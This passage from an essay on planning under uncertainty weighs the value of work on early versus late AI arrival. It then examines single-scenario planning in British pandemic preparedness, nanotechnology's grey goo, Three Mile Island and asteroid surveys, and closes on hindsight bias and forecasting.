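That calculation assumes that work done now does not affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows in proportion to the work it has already received, so a 1 per cent boost today is still a 1 per cent boost decades from now. The value of new work then depends on how much work each scenario has already received. The researchers' median guess was that the late scenario had received three times as much as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

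Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two and tentatively concluded that early scenarios deserved more attention than they were getting. The individual guesses hardly support even that, since multiplying the lowest answer to each question in the first calculation gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. I find his remark about embarrassment more persuasive. If early arrival has a 1 per cent chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100, so too few people will probably volunteer.

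The argument also depends on returns falling from the start. If a project needs 40 person-years before it achieves anything and the early scenario leaves time for only 20, people have a good reason to neglect that scenario, because their work on the project couldn't help.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds several objections. It compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people time to understand the problem better and to build up money and staff. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

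The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden, early transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. It is worth less in the 2045 world than in the 2035 one, mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. On these figures, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by up to one and a half points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start immediately may well achieve this larger reduction. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For work that improves the future in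 other ways, Forethought favours focusing on dates more than ten years away.

Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its percentages are guesses based on other guesses, but its distinction between workers and funders doesn't depend on them. An experienced engineer and a foundation can agree about every probability and still be right to prepare for different years. Neither needs to settle on a single date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that the lasting disagreement among experts should leave us with a wide range of possible arrival dates. Someone who accepts this will give weight to both early and late scenarios, and then has to ask how quickly returns fall in each.

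### What anyone has measured

It would help to know c, but the values people use for AI risk are mostly judgements, like the answers Cotton-Barratt collected from his colleagues. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of existential risk, starting from 50 per cent, so removing all of it takes about fifty years. The essay mentions that returns might fall as researchers use up the easy problems, but its estimate treats them as constant. If returns were constant in every scenario, the council would do best to put all its effort into the scenario where a year's work removed the most loss, until none of that loss was left.

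Gan's model is much more elaborate and has the same difficulty. In its baseline, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research slows that research to about 71 per cent of its former pace. Extra safety work, done mostly early on with computing power taken from customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Gan says that these results describe a scenario built from judgements about risk.

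For science as a whole, it is disputed whether the return is even positive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the possibility that it brings on a "time of perils", a period of unusual danger from new technology. Slowing science might postpone that period, but if later discoveries would end it, speeding science up might get us through it sooner. The paper's estimate of the danger comes from a forecasting tournament. Forecasts are a reasonable source when there are no records, but they are still opinions.

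Economists can measure the returns to some kinds of research, for example by comparing wheat yields before and after a breeding programme or by counting patents. To measure the returns to research on preventing a disaster that has never happened, they would have to know how likely the disaster would have been without the research. Researchers can look for rougher signs that returns in their field are falling, such as new recruits struggling to find a question that nobody else has taken. But this only shows how crowded the field has become, and most of the danger may still remain.

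## How fields that planned around one scenario fared

Nobody can measure those returns in advance, but several fields have planned around one scenario for long enough to show what can happen. British pandemic planners, nanotechnologists and reactor engineers all have a reputation for focusing on the wrong danger. Astronomers focused just as narrowly on finding large asteroids and did well.

### Pandemic influenza in Britain

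Before 2020, British officials assessed each kind of emergency with a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a version of the event that was challenging but plausible. They had two for new infectious diseases. In the 2019 assessment, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while an outbreak of any other emerging disease would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200.

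Covid-19 was far closer in scale to the influenza scenario, but it wasn't influenza. The UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) lists five flaws in how officials assessed risk, the first being that they relied too much on a single scenario and on how likely it was. They assumed that preparing for influenza would prepare the country for any pandemic, so they had no reason to ask what a different disease would require. Some of them summed up this belief as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

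The UK's planners had good reasons to choose influenza. Experts throughout the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale health emergency a country could face. For other diseases, the health department relied on data from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus with one confirmed case in the UK. Its expert committee thought another outbreak of that size was likely. The committee also warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger, but the scenario stayed the same.

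The gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 directly affected testing and contact tracing. Officials expected basic contact tracing to stop a disease like SARS, so they kept a system that could follow a few hundred cases. England's programme for dangerous airborne infections had four treatment centres with two beds each. For influenza, officials followed the health department's *The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (DHSC, 2011), which assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. They therefore saw little use for tracing in a pandemic and planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths. If half of 67 million people fell ill and 2.5 per cent of those died, there would be 837,500 deaths.

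Responding to Covid-19 required the methods of the SARS plan on the scale of the influenza plan. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, testified that his agency had never planned to do mass testing or mass contact tracing. The government had to build both from almost nothing during the pandemic. It also imposed a lockdown that no plan had covered, which was part of the reason the economy shrank by a quarter between February and April 2020.

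Officials had nearly noticed the gap. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing paper on South Korea. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing paper.

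### How much the choice of influenza mattered

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that targeting the wrong virus was a much smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" behind the strategy, which was to cope with a disaster instead of preventing it. His argument is good, although it suited him to blame a strategy he had inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it in place. If officials had added a scenario in which a coronavirus killed 800,000 people and planned for it in the same way, they would still have had no contact tracers. Planning to stop influenza from spreading might have given them laboratories and staff that they could switch to Covid-19.

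The two errors are hard to separate, though. The same officials believed that tracing would work against one disease and that containment was hopeless against another. A scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza would have forced them to decide which belief applied.

The country was also unprepared for an influenza pandemic, the scenario it had planned for. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated severe influenza and found that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient. By June 2020, work on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons was still incomplete. The board responsible for that work did not meet for a year from November 2018, because of staff shortages and because officials had been moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett thinks the board would have missed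 its deadline anyway. Planning for more scenarios would have needed staff from the same overstretched offices, and hospitals that were full every winter had little room for more patients, whatever their disease.

Yellowhammer had some benefits too. The minister Oliver Dowden said it made the UK "match fit" for Covid-19, since the government had hired about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The government had also built up stocks of critical medicines. Ministers have an obvious reason to say this, but it's plausible that preparing for one scenario helped with another.

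Katharine Hammond gave the best defence of the officials. From 2016 to 2020 she directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments. She testified that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that the system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency. She said her office "did not realistically have the capacity" for the work that several pandemic scenarios would have required.

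Hallett accepts that influenza was, and remains, the greatest risk of this kind. She thinks it was rational to have a scenario for it and another for a small outbreak, but wrong to exclude everything in between. She disagrees with witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. People tend to find an outcome more predictable once they know it, but some of her evidence predates the pandemic. The World Health Organization listed both diseases as urgent research priorities in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an infection nobody had yet identified.

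Hammond's defence is a good reason for not writing twenty detailed plans, but a weaker one for not considering one more scenario. A few people could have spent a week asking what would happen if SARS spread as easily as influenza, and discovered that the country had no way to trace more than a few hundred cases. Fixing that would have cost a great deal, but ministers could at least have decided whether to pay.

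### What Britain changed

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the national risk assessment for the government in 2021. It advised officials to write a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised them to set priorities by how much harm an event could do and how prepared the country was, and to give less weight to likelihood. Likelihood is hard to judge, and an unlikely event can still be disastrous.

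Officials included more general pandemic scenarios in the 2022 assessment. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario and said departments now had to write several. It kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for equipment and skills that could help in many emergencies. It also promised to pilot the Academy's preparedness-based method by 2026.

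In March 2026 the UK Government replaced its influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. Planners now start from the five main routes by which infections spread: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. They are to prepare and test response plans for all five. This keeps the number of plans manageable and still covers diseases nobody has seen, as long as they spread by one of these routes. The UK Health Security Agency will also build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*.

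Influenza still ranks high among the risks. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR* reports that in June 2026 the agency ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest risk, giving influenza and new coronaviruses as examples. The new approach has had one large rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, in which every government department took part in autumn 2025. UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* calls it the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. The full findings are due in winter 2026. Britain also held many exercises before Covid-19, so the more useful evidence will be how many of the lessons have been acted on two or three years later.

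### Grey goo

In nanotechnology, one frightening scenario came to represent the whole danger. *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer Eric Drexler, described machines that could build products with atomic precision. It included a worst case, which became known as "grey goo", in which tiny machines copied themselves out of control. Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had worried that benefits such as a cure for cancer would lead people to ignore the risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the technology.

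Simple arithmetic helps explain why the scenario caught on. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a set of interview notes, gives the example of a factory that can copy itself in a day. After 30 days of doubling, there would be 2³⁰ factories, or slightly over a billion.

Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that nobody had a good reason to build anything like grey goo. A desktop machine supplied with prepared materials would make products more simply and efficiently than a swarm that had to get its materials from its surroundings. Drexler wanted people to picture a machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer. Phoenix told GiveWell that a goo machine would need a miniature mobile factory, a way to harvest and process raw material, and a small computer to control it. It would also have to be too small to clean up easily. He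 expected other dangers to arise well before anyone could build such a machine.

Phoenix worried most about war, which these factories could make more likely even without weapons that copy themselves. A country with the factories could design new weapons quickly and double its stock of them every few days. Its rivals might see that they were about to fall hopelessly behind and attack while they still could. Phoenix thought attacking with such weapons would be much easier than defending against them, and that the weapons would change too fast for countries to rely on the kind of calculation that underlies nuclear deterrence.

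This ranking of dangers is persuasive if such factories are possible. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in a public exchange with Drexler in 2003 that they were not, and nobody has built one since. The argument for this ranking also deals better with accidents than with malice, and Phoenix himself thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually.

Drexler also claimed that the fear of goo had diverted attention from these more serious dangers. He said that researchers in other kinds of nanotechnology wanted to distance themselves from the scenario, which led to false scientific denials of his original ideas. Phoenix similarly told GiveWell that leaders of the field opposed work on atomically precise manufacturing because they feared that talk of its risks would cost them funding. He estimated total spending on such work at about $1 million a year.

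Both men wanted more research on this kind of manufacturing, so they aren't neutral about why it received so little. Phoenix said that scientists began to suffer in the mid-1990s for working on it, but one of the organisations he blamed, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, dates from 2000. He also mentioned that many people doubted the technology was possible, which could explain the lack of money even if grey goo played no part.

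Independent evidence for the diversion is thin. Grey goo reached a wide audience through Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002. But in a survey of Americans that Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published in 2004, most people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. When asked which of several dangers was most important to avoid, more people chose a loss of privacy or an arms race than self-replicating robots. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology to the British government in the same year. They covered grey goo briefly in an annex and gave much more space to whether tiny manufactured particles were toxic.

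There is also little sign that anyone spent much money or time on preventing grey goo, so it can't have drawn many researchers away from arms races. By contrast, British planners took influenza seriously and paid for preparations against it. If the grey goo scenario did harm, it was probably by making neighbouring subjects disreputable. A scientist who wanted to study weapons made by nanofactories would first have had to convince colleagues that she wasn't talking about nanobugs. Nobody has built a nanofactory yet, so the damage so far is at most some missed research.

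### The large pipe break

Reactor engineers chose their scenario more carefully. Before licensing a nuclear plant, American regulators required its designers to show that it could withstand a set of *design-basis accidents*. Most attention went to a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Nuclear fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that loses its water can soon melt. Engineers therefore installed emergency pumps that started automatically, because no operator could react fast enough.

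The argument for planning around the hardest case is that the same plan should also cover easier ones. For example, pumps that can replace the water lost through a huge break should also be able to handle a small leak.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gave reasons to pay more attention to small leaks. Rasmussen's team drew diagrams of how one failure could follow another and estimated the probability of each step. They estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and of a break in the smallest class they considered at about 1 in 1,000. By 1979 American plants had operated for about 400 reactor-years, so the expected number of breaks was 0.04 for large ones and 0.4 for the smallest. The team also found that small breaks, together with disturbances such as a loss of the water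 supply to the steam generators, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did.

Critics attacked the study's numbers. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in those numbers. But the group agreed that small leaks, disturbances and human error were important, and thought that neither regulators nor researchers were giving them enough priority.

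The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

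The emergency pumps started automatically, as the engineers had intended. Water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam was forcing up the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators took the rising level to mean that the system was getting too full, which they had been trained to avoid, so they cut the flow from the pumps. The top of the core was soon out of the water, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and the main effect on people's health was mental distress.

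President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report of October 1979 described a preoccupation with large breaks in the cooling system, and an attitude that anyone who could control those need not worry much about lesser accidents. The commissioners saw that this was wrong because a large break happens so fast that machines have to deal with it, whereas a small one can develop over hours and requires people who understand what is happening. Large breaks were the hardest case for the pumps but not for the operators, so engineers who planned for them had left the operators almost entirely out of the problem.

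But the focus on large breaks also gave the plant the emergency pumps it needed. The commissioners concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left them running. If the field had divided its effort evenly between large and small breaks from the start, plants might have had better-trained operators but weaker pumps, and it isn't obvious that this would have been safer.

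Other failures contributed. Someone had left two valves closed in the backup water supply, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes. The most damaging was the reactor supplier's failure to act on a warning. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake with the pumps. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but it still hadn't done so thirteen months later, when the accident happened at Three Mile Island. Perhaps people who worried mainly about large breaks found it easier to put such a memorandum aside, but ordinary disorganisation would also explain the delay.

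The commissioners who investigated Three Mile Island thought the Reactor Safety Study's figures should have led people to expect such an accident by 1979. Unlike the British officials who never assessed a pandemic-scale coronavirus, the nuclear industry had an analysis that pointed to risks outside the scenario it planned around. That analysis had been in print for more than three years, but the industry was slow to change its training and research to match.

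### Asteroids more than a kilometre across

Astronomers did better with an even narrower target. In 1998 NASA gave itself ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than one kilometre across.

They chose this size because an asteroid much larger than that could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an asteroid or comet about two kilometres across would strike the Earth in the next century and kill a large part of the population. Smaller objects hit far more often, but each would do only local or regional damage. By the estimates of the time, large objects accounted for most of the expected deaths.

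The astronomers finished slightly late. In 2011 the team behind NEOWISE, an infrared space telescope survey, estimated that there were about 981 near-Earth asteroids of this size. Astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93 per cent.

Astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids their catalogue was missing by searching the sky again without using it. If a new search picks up 100 large asteroids and 93 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 93 per cent complete. This method slightly overestimates completeness, because an asteroid that is easy for one telescope to see is often easy for another. An infrared telescope helped to correct for this by detecting the asteroids' heat, including that of dark ones that reflect too little sunlight for ordinary telescopes to find easily.

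The asteroid problem suited a narrow target for several reasons. The population of large asteroids is fixed, and the harm each could do depends mainly on its size and speed. Their orbits are regular enough for astronomers to calculate most of them about a century ahead. Asteroids also don't react to preparations against them, whereas an enemy who sees his opponent preparing for one attack can choose another.

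Finding the asteroids also removed most of the risk. Before the survey, any undiscovered asteroid could have been on course to hit Earth. Once astronomers had found one and calculated that it would miss, nobody had to do anything more about it for decades. Pandemic planners can't rule out a virus in the same way, because a catalogued virus can still mutate or move to a new host. The search was also cheap. NASA's inspector general later put the 2009 budget of the agency's near-Earth object programme at about $4 million, so it hardly prevented anyone from studying other dangers.

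The target excluded comets that arrive from the outer solar system with little warning, as well as small asteroids. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across that no one had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Yet almost no one concluded that astronomers had been wrong to look for large asteroids first, since one a kilometre wide could have killed about a billion people.

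The survey's managers could also tell when to move on to smaller asteroids, because these made up more of the remaining risk as fewer large ones were left to find. The same telescopes had already detected thousands of smaller asteroids, and in 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. There are perhaps 25,000 of these much fainter objects, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. Even so, the new target let the field concentrate on one range of sizes at a time without staying on the first for too long. British pandemic planners would have benefited from a similar signal, but they could not have learned how much risk remained from coronaviruses by counting influenza preparations.

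### The cases people don't remember

Britain, nanotechnology and Three Mile Island are familiar warnings, but three failures in four cases don't show how often planning around one scenario fails. People mostly learn about a field's choice of scenario after something has gone wrong. Governments appoint commissions to investigate disasters, and later writers rely on their detailed reports, but periods without a disaster don't get comparable inquiries.

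Suppose that 80 out of 100 fields concentrate on one scenario, 20 spread their effort across several, and one field in ten in each group suffers a disaster. About eight of the ten disasters will be in fields that concentrated, so someone who read only the reports on disasters would see mostly those fields, even though concentrating had made no difference. Finding out whether it matters requires comparing the disaster rates in the two groups, here 8 out of 80 and 2 out of 20, but almost nobody has collected the cases where no disaster happened.

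Disaster reports are likely to favour planning for several scenarios. After a disaster in a field that planned around one scenario, investigators can usually point to another that somebody ignored. In a field that spread its effort, they would probably find a few people working on the right scenario with too little money, and blame the lack of resources. Fewer readers would take this as a warning against spreading effort.

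Planning around one scenario can also look like a waste of money even when it succeeds. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the work prevented more or was never needed. Even the asteroid survey counts as a success only because it nearly met its own target on time. Impacts of that size are so rare that we would almost certainly have escaped one without it.

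Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic, and in 2009 it faced one, swine flu. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the government, called it proportionate and effective. The mild virus was an easy test, and she warned that a more severe one would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Still, planners had chosen the right disease, and people rarely cite 2009 as an example of single-scenario planning that worked. If the virus of 2020 had been a severe influenza, the findings of Exercise Cygnus suggest that many people would have died in overcrowded hospitals, but nobody would have said that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

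The individual cases are still useful. Hallett's account of how officials ended up with contact tracing for hundreds of patients but not for millions doesn't depend on how common such failures are. Comparing places that faced the same danger also helps, because it includes some that did better. South Korea faced the same virus as Britain in January 2020 and was quickly able to detect and isolate cases. After its MERS outbreak, it had added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast. Taiwan, which had been through SARS, also expanded testing quickly.

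These two may have been planning around one scenario almost as much as Britain was. Both had prepared after a serious coronavirus outbreak of their own, and the next pandemic happened to be another coronavirus. They weren't merely lucky, though, because their laboratories would have been useful against many diseases.

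## What explaining the past allows us to forecast

South Korea and Taiwan prepared for another coronavirus because they understood what had gone wrong in their last outbreak. People often choose a dominant scenario for their field in much the same way, by explaining a past event and expecting the same causes to work again. If their own field has no disasters to explain, they borrow an explanation of the nuclear arms race or of economic growth. But a correct explanation of the past can still be of little help in predicting what comes next.

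### Explanations as late predictions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that anyone who can fully explain an event could also have predicted it. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube. It then rises quickly as the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass.

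A full explanation of this combines particular facts, such as the glass tube and the hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury conduct heat and expand. If C₁ to Cₖ stand for the facts and L₁ to Lᵣ for the laws, the event E follows by logic:

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

Somebody who knew the facts and the laws beforehand could have predicted E. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that E happened. Philosophers call this the *symmetry thesis*. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded from it that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event.

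Hempel and Oppenheim knew that most everyday explanations fail this test. We say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but plenty of tyres burst without overturning the car. In the autumn of 1946, American cotton prices fell so sharply that three exchanges suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a New Orleans speculator who started selling because he feared his holdings were too large, and smaller speculators who panicked and followed him. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this explanation incomplete because it relies on regularities in how frightened investors behave, which nobody could state precisely. Most explanations of wars and industrial accidents are much more like the cotton example than the thermometer example.

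The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that an explanation can be good even if it could not have served as a forecast. Paresis, a form of brain damage, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A doctor can therefore explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, even though, if she had known only about the syphilis, she should have predicted that he would not develop paresis.

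Hempel's answer to such cases was that syphilis is only part of the explanation, since it doesn't explain why this patient developed the disease and others with syphilis didn't. The two men were arguing partly about what counts as an explanation. A planner doesn't need to settle that, because both agreed that the doctor couldn't have forecast the disease from what she knew.

The symmetry also fails in the other direction. Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that a falling barometer is a good sign of rain but a terrible explanation of it. She says most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s.

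### From a cause to a probability

Suppose our imaginary town has records for 100 years, with floods in ten of them. The hillsides upstream were soaked before the heavy rain came in nine of the ten flood years, but they were also soaked in 30 of the 90 years without a flood. Soaked hillsides seem to explain the past floods very well, but the chance of a flood in a year with soaked hillsides is only 9 out of 39, or about 23 per cent, so the council would usually be wrong to expect one.

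This is still worth knowing, since the chance is under 2 per cent in other years. But the council would be wrong to conclude from "nearly every flood followed wet hillsides" that "wet hillsides nearly always lead to a flood". That mistake is easy to make when histories cover only the disasters.

An explanation supports even a forecast of 23 per cent only if it meets two requirements. First, someone must be able to observe the cause in time. Anyone can see wet hillsides in February, but a weakness deep inside the embankment might become visible only when the bank gives way. Second, the generalisation must still hold in the new conditions. If a company builds a reservoir upstream, the old records no longer describe the river. A new technology tends to cause the second problem, because it can change the conditions under which people gathered the evidence.

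A well-supported explanation of a past event may not allow anyone to forecast the next one. Most geologists accept that an asteroid impact helped to kill the dinosaurs, because rocks of the right age contain unusually large amounts of iridium, as well as quartz grains deformed by a violent shock. But nobody could work out the date of the next impact from those rocks. Astronomers forecast impacts by measuring the orbits of asteroids still in space, and in that case both conditions hold. Cleland argues in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that scientists who study the distant past often accept an explanation without any successful prediction, because the predictions they can make are usually too vague to test it.

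Douglas wants to bring prediction back into accounts of explanation without the old symmetry between the two. She thinks a scientific explanation should help people come up with new predictions they can test, and she is suspicious of explanations that don't. A prediction in her sense can concern the past, as long as the person making it doesn't yet know the answer. This gives planners an easy way to check a theory. Before the council relies on its theory about hillsides, it could ask someone who hasn't seen a neighbouring valley's flood records to apply the theory there.

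### What people remember about the odds

Explanations of the past seem more useful for forecasting than they are, partly because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the description alone. Four other groups did the same, but Fischhoff first told each group that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

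People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those who had heard that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. People also gave higher probabilities to outcomes that Fischhoff had falsely reported. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts in the description they thought mattered. In further experiments, people gave the reported outcome too high a probability even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other people who didn't know it would.

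Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found something similar with real forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened.

Fischhoff's volunteers read short descriptions of obscure wars, so it is hard to say how large the bias would be in a historian who has read thousands of documents. She knows far more than the volunteers did about what people believed at the time, but she has also spent years arranging the evidence into an account that leads to the known result.

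### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter tried to reconstruct what American officials could have known before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. They could read Japan's most secret diplomatic codes and usually predicted its diplomatic moves. She concluded that they failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material, not a lack of relevant material (quoted in the introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski 2009). She called evidence that pointed to the attack *signals* and everything that pointed elsewhere *noise*. Other intelligence suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and earlier false alarms had made officials less watchful.

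Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, nobody could sort the intelligence reports into signals and noise, because that required knowing where Japan would attack. If Japan had attacked Siberia instead, historians would have found warnings of that in the same files and wondered how anyone missed them.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack on Hawaii, then receives a report that is three times as likely to turn up if the attack is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds of 5 to 95 by three gives 15 to 95, or a probability of about 14 per cent. A second report of the same quality from an independent source would raise it to about 32 per cent, but if both reports repeat the same rumour, she should stay at 14. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later model inspired by Pearl Harbor, an analyst updates her scenarios this way while deciding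 whether to alert her superiors or wait for more evidence.

A historian who knows the attack happened can pick ten such reports from the archive and make it look obvious. The analyst at the time had those ten mixed in with a great many others, some of which lowered the probability of an attack again.

In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, A. R. Northridge instead blames stereotypes for the same failure. Many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and had eyesight too poor for flying or bombing, although foreign observers of the war in China had seen how capable Japanese forces were. Northridge recalls an American professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and that the attack would almost certainly include a raid on Hawaii. The professor had no secret information, but he had lived in East Asia and read the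 newspapers.

His success suggests that the attack was foreseeable, but it is hard to know how much credit to give him. That same weekend, well-known officials, journalists and scholars met in a Midwestern city to discuss "Peace in the Pacific" and broadly agreed that the United States was unlikely to be drawn into a war there. People remember the professor because he was right, but someone choosing between these experts on 5 December would have needed another reason to believe him.

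The two explanations of Pearl Harbor can both be true, and both contain useful advice, but they came with opposite forecasts. Northridge thought that better weapons and intelligence gathering had made another surprise attack of this kind unlikely. According to the publisher's summary of Wohlstetter's book, the lesson is that surprise attacks would be harder to detect in the age of the hydrogen bomb. Both forecasts depended on what had changed since 1941, which no explanation of the attack could establish.

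### Two million cables

Pearl Harbor is a single case, and Wohlstetter chose it because the warning failed. Joseph Risi and colleagues looked for a more systematic test in *Predicting History* (2019). They collected almost two million cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979, and estimated how important each one seemed at the time from how officials had handled it, including its urgency and secrecy. They then checked which cables government historians had chosen decades later for the official documentary history of American foreign policy, which included only about one in a thousand.

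The officials' sense of importance was a poor guide to the historians' choices. The historians passed over many cables that had seemed important to officials and selected others that had attracted little attention. Risi and colleagues also trained computer models on the cables. The models found some of the cables the historians had chosen, but missed many others and flagged too many that the historians had ignored.

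This task is very difficult even for a good judge because important cables are rare. If 2,000 out of two million cables are important, an official who recognises 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest would raise 1,600 correct warnings and almost 20,000 false ones. Only about 7 per cent of his warnings would be right. The same arithmetic applies to anyone watching for early signs of a rare catastrophe.

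The study measures foresight imperfectly, because officials mark a cable urgent when it needs an answer that day, regardless of whether historians will think it important forty years later. The historians may also have chosen documents that fit their existing accounts of the 1970s. Still, the study is a better test than asking retired diplomats what they noticed, since they now know which events mattered.

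### Experts with one idea and experts with many

From the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and later compared them with what happened. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

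On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each possibility the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. About 15 per cent of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not.

The experts' politics and qualifications made little difference to their accuracy, but their way of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between *hedgehogs*, who know one big thing, and *foxes*, who know many things. Hedgehogs explained events through one favourite theory and confidently applied it to new cases. Foxes combined several explanations and changed their minds more readily. The foxes made better forecasts, while the hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions about their own subject, perhaps because they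 knew enough to explain away facts that didn't fit their theory.

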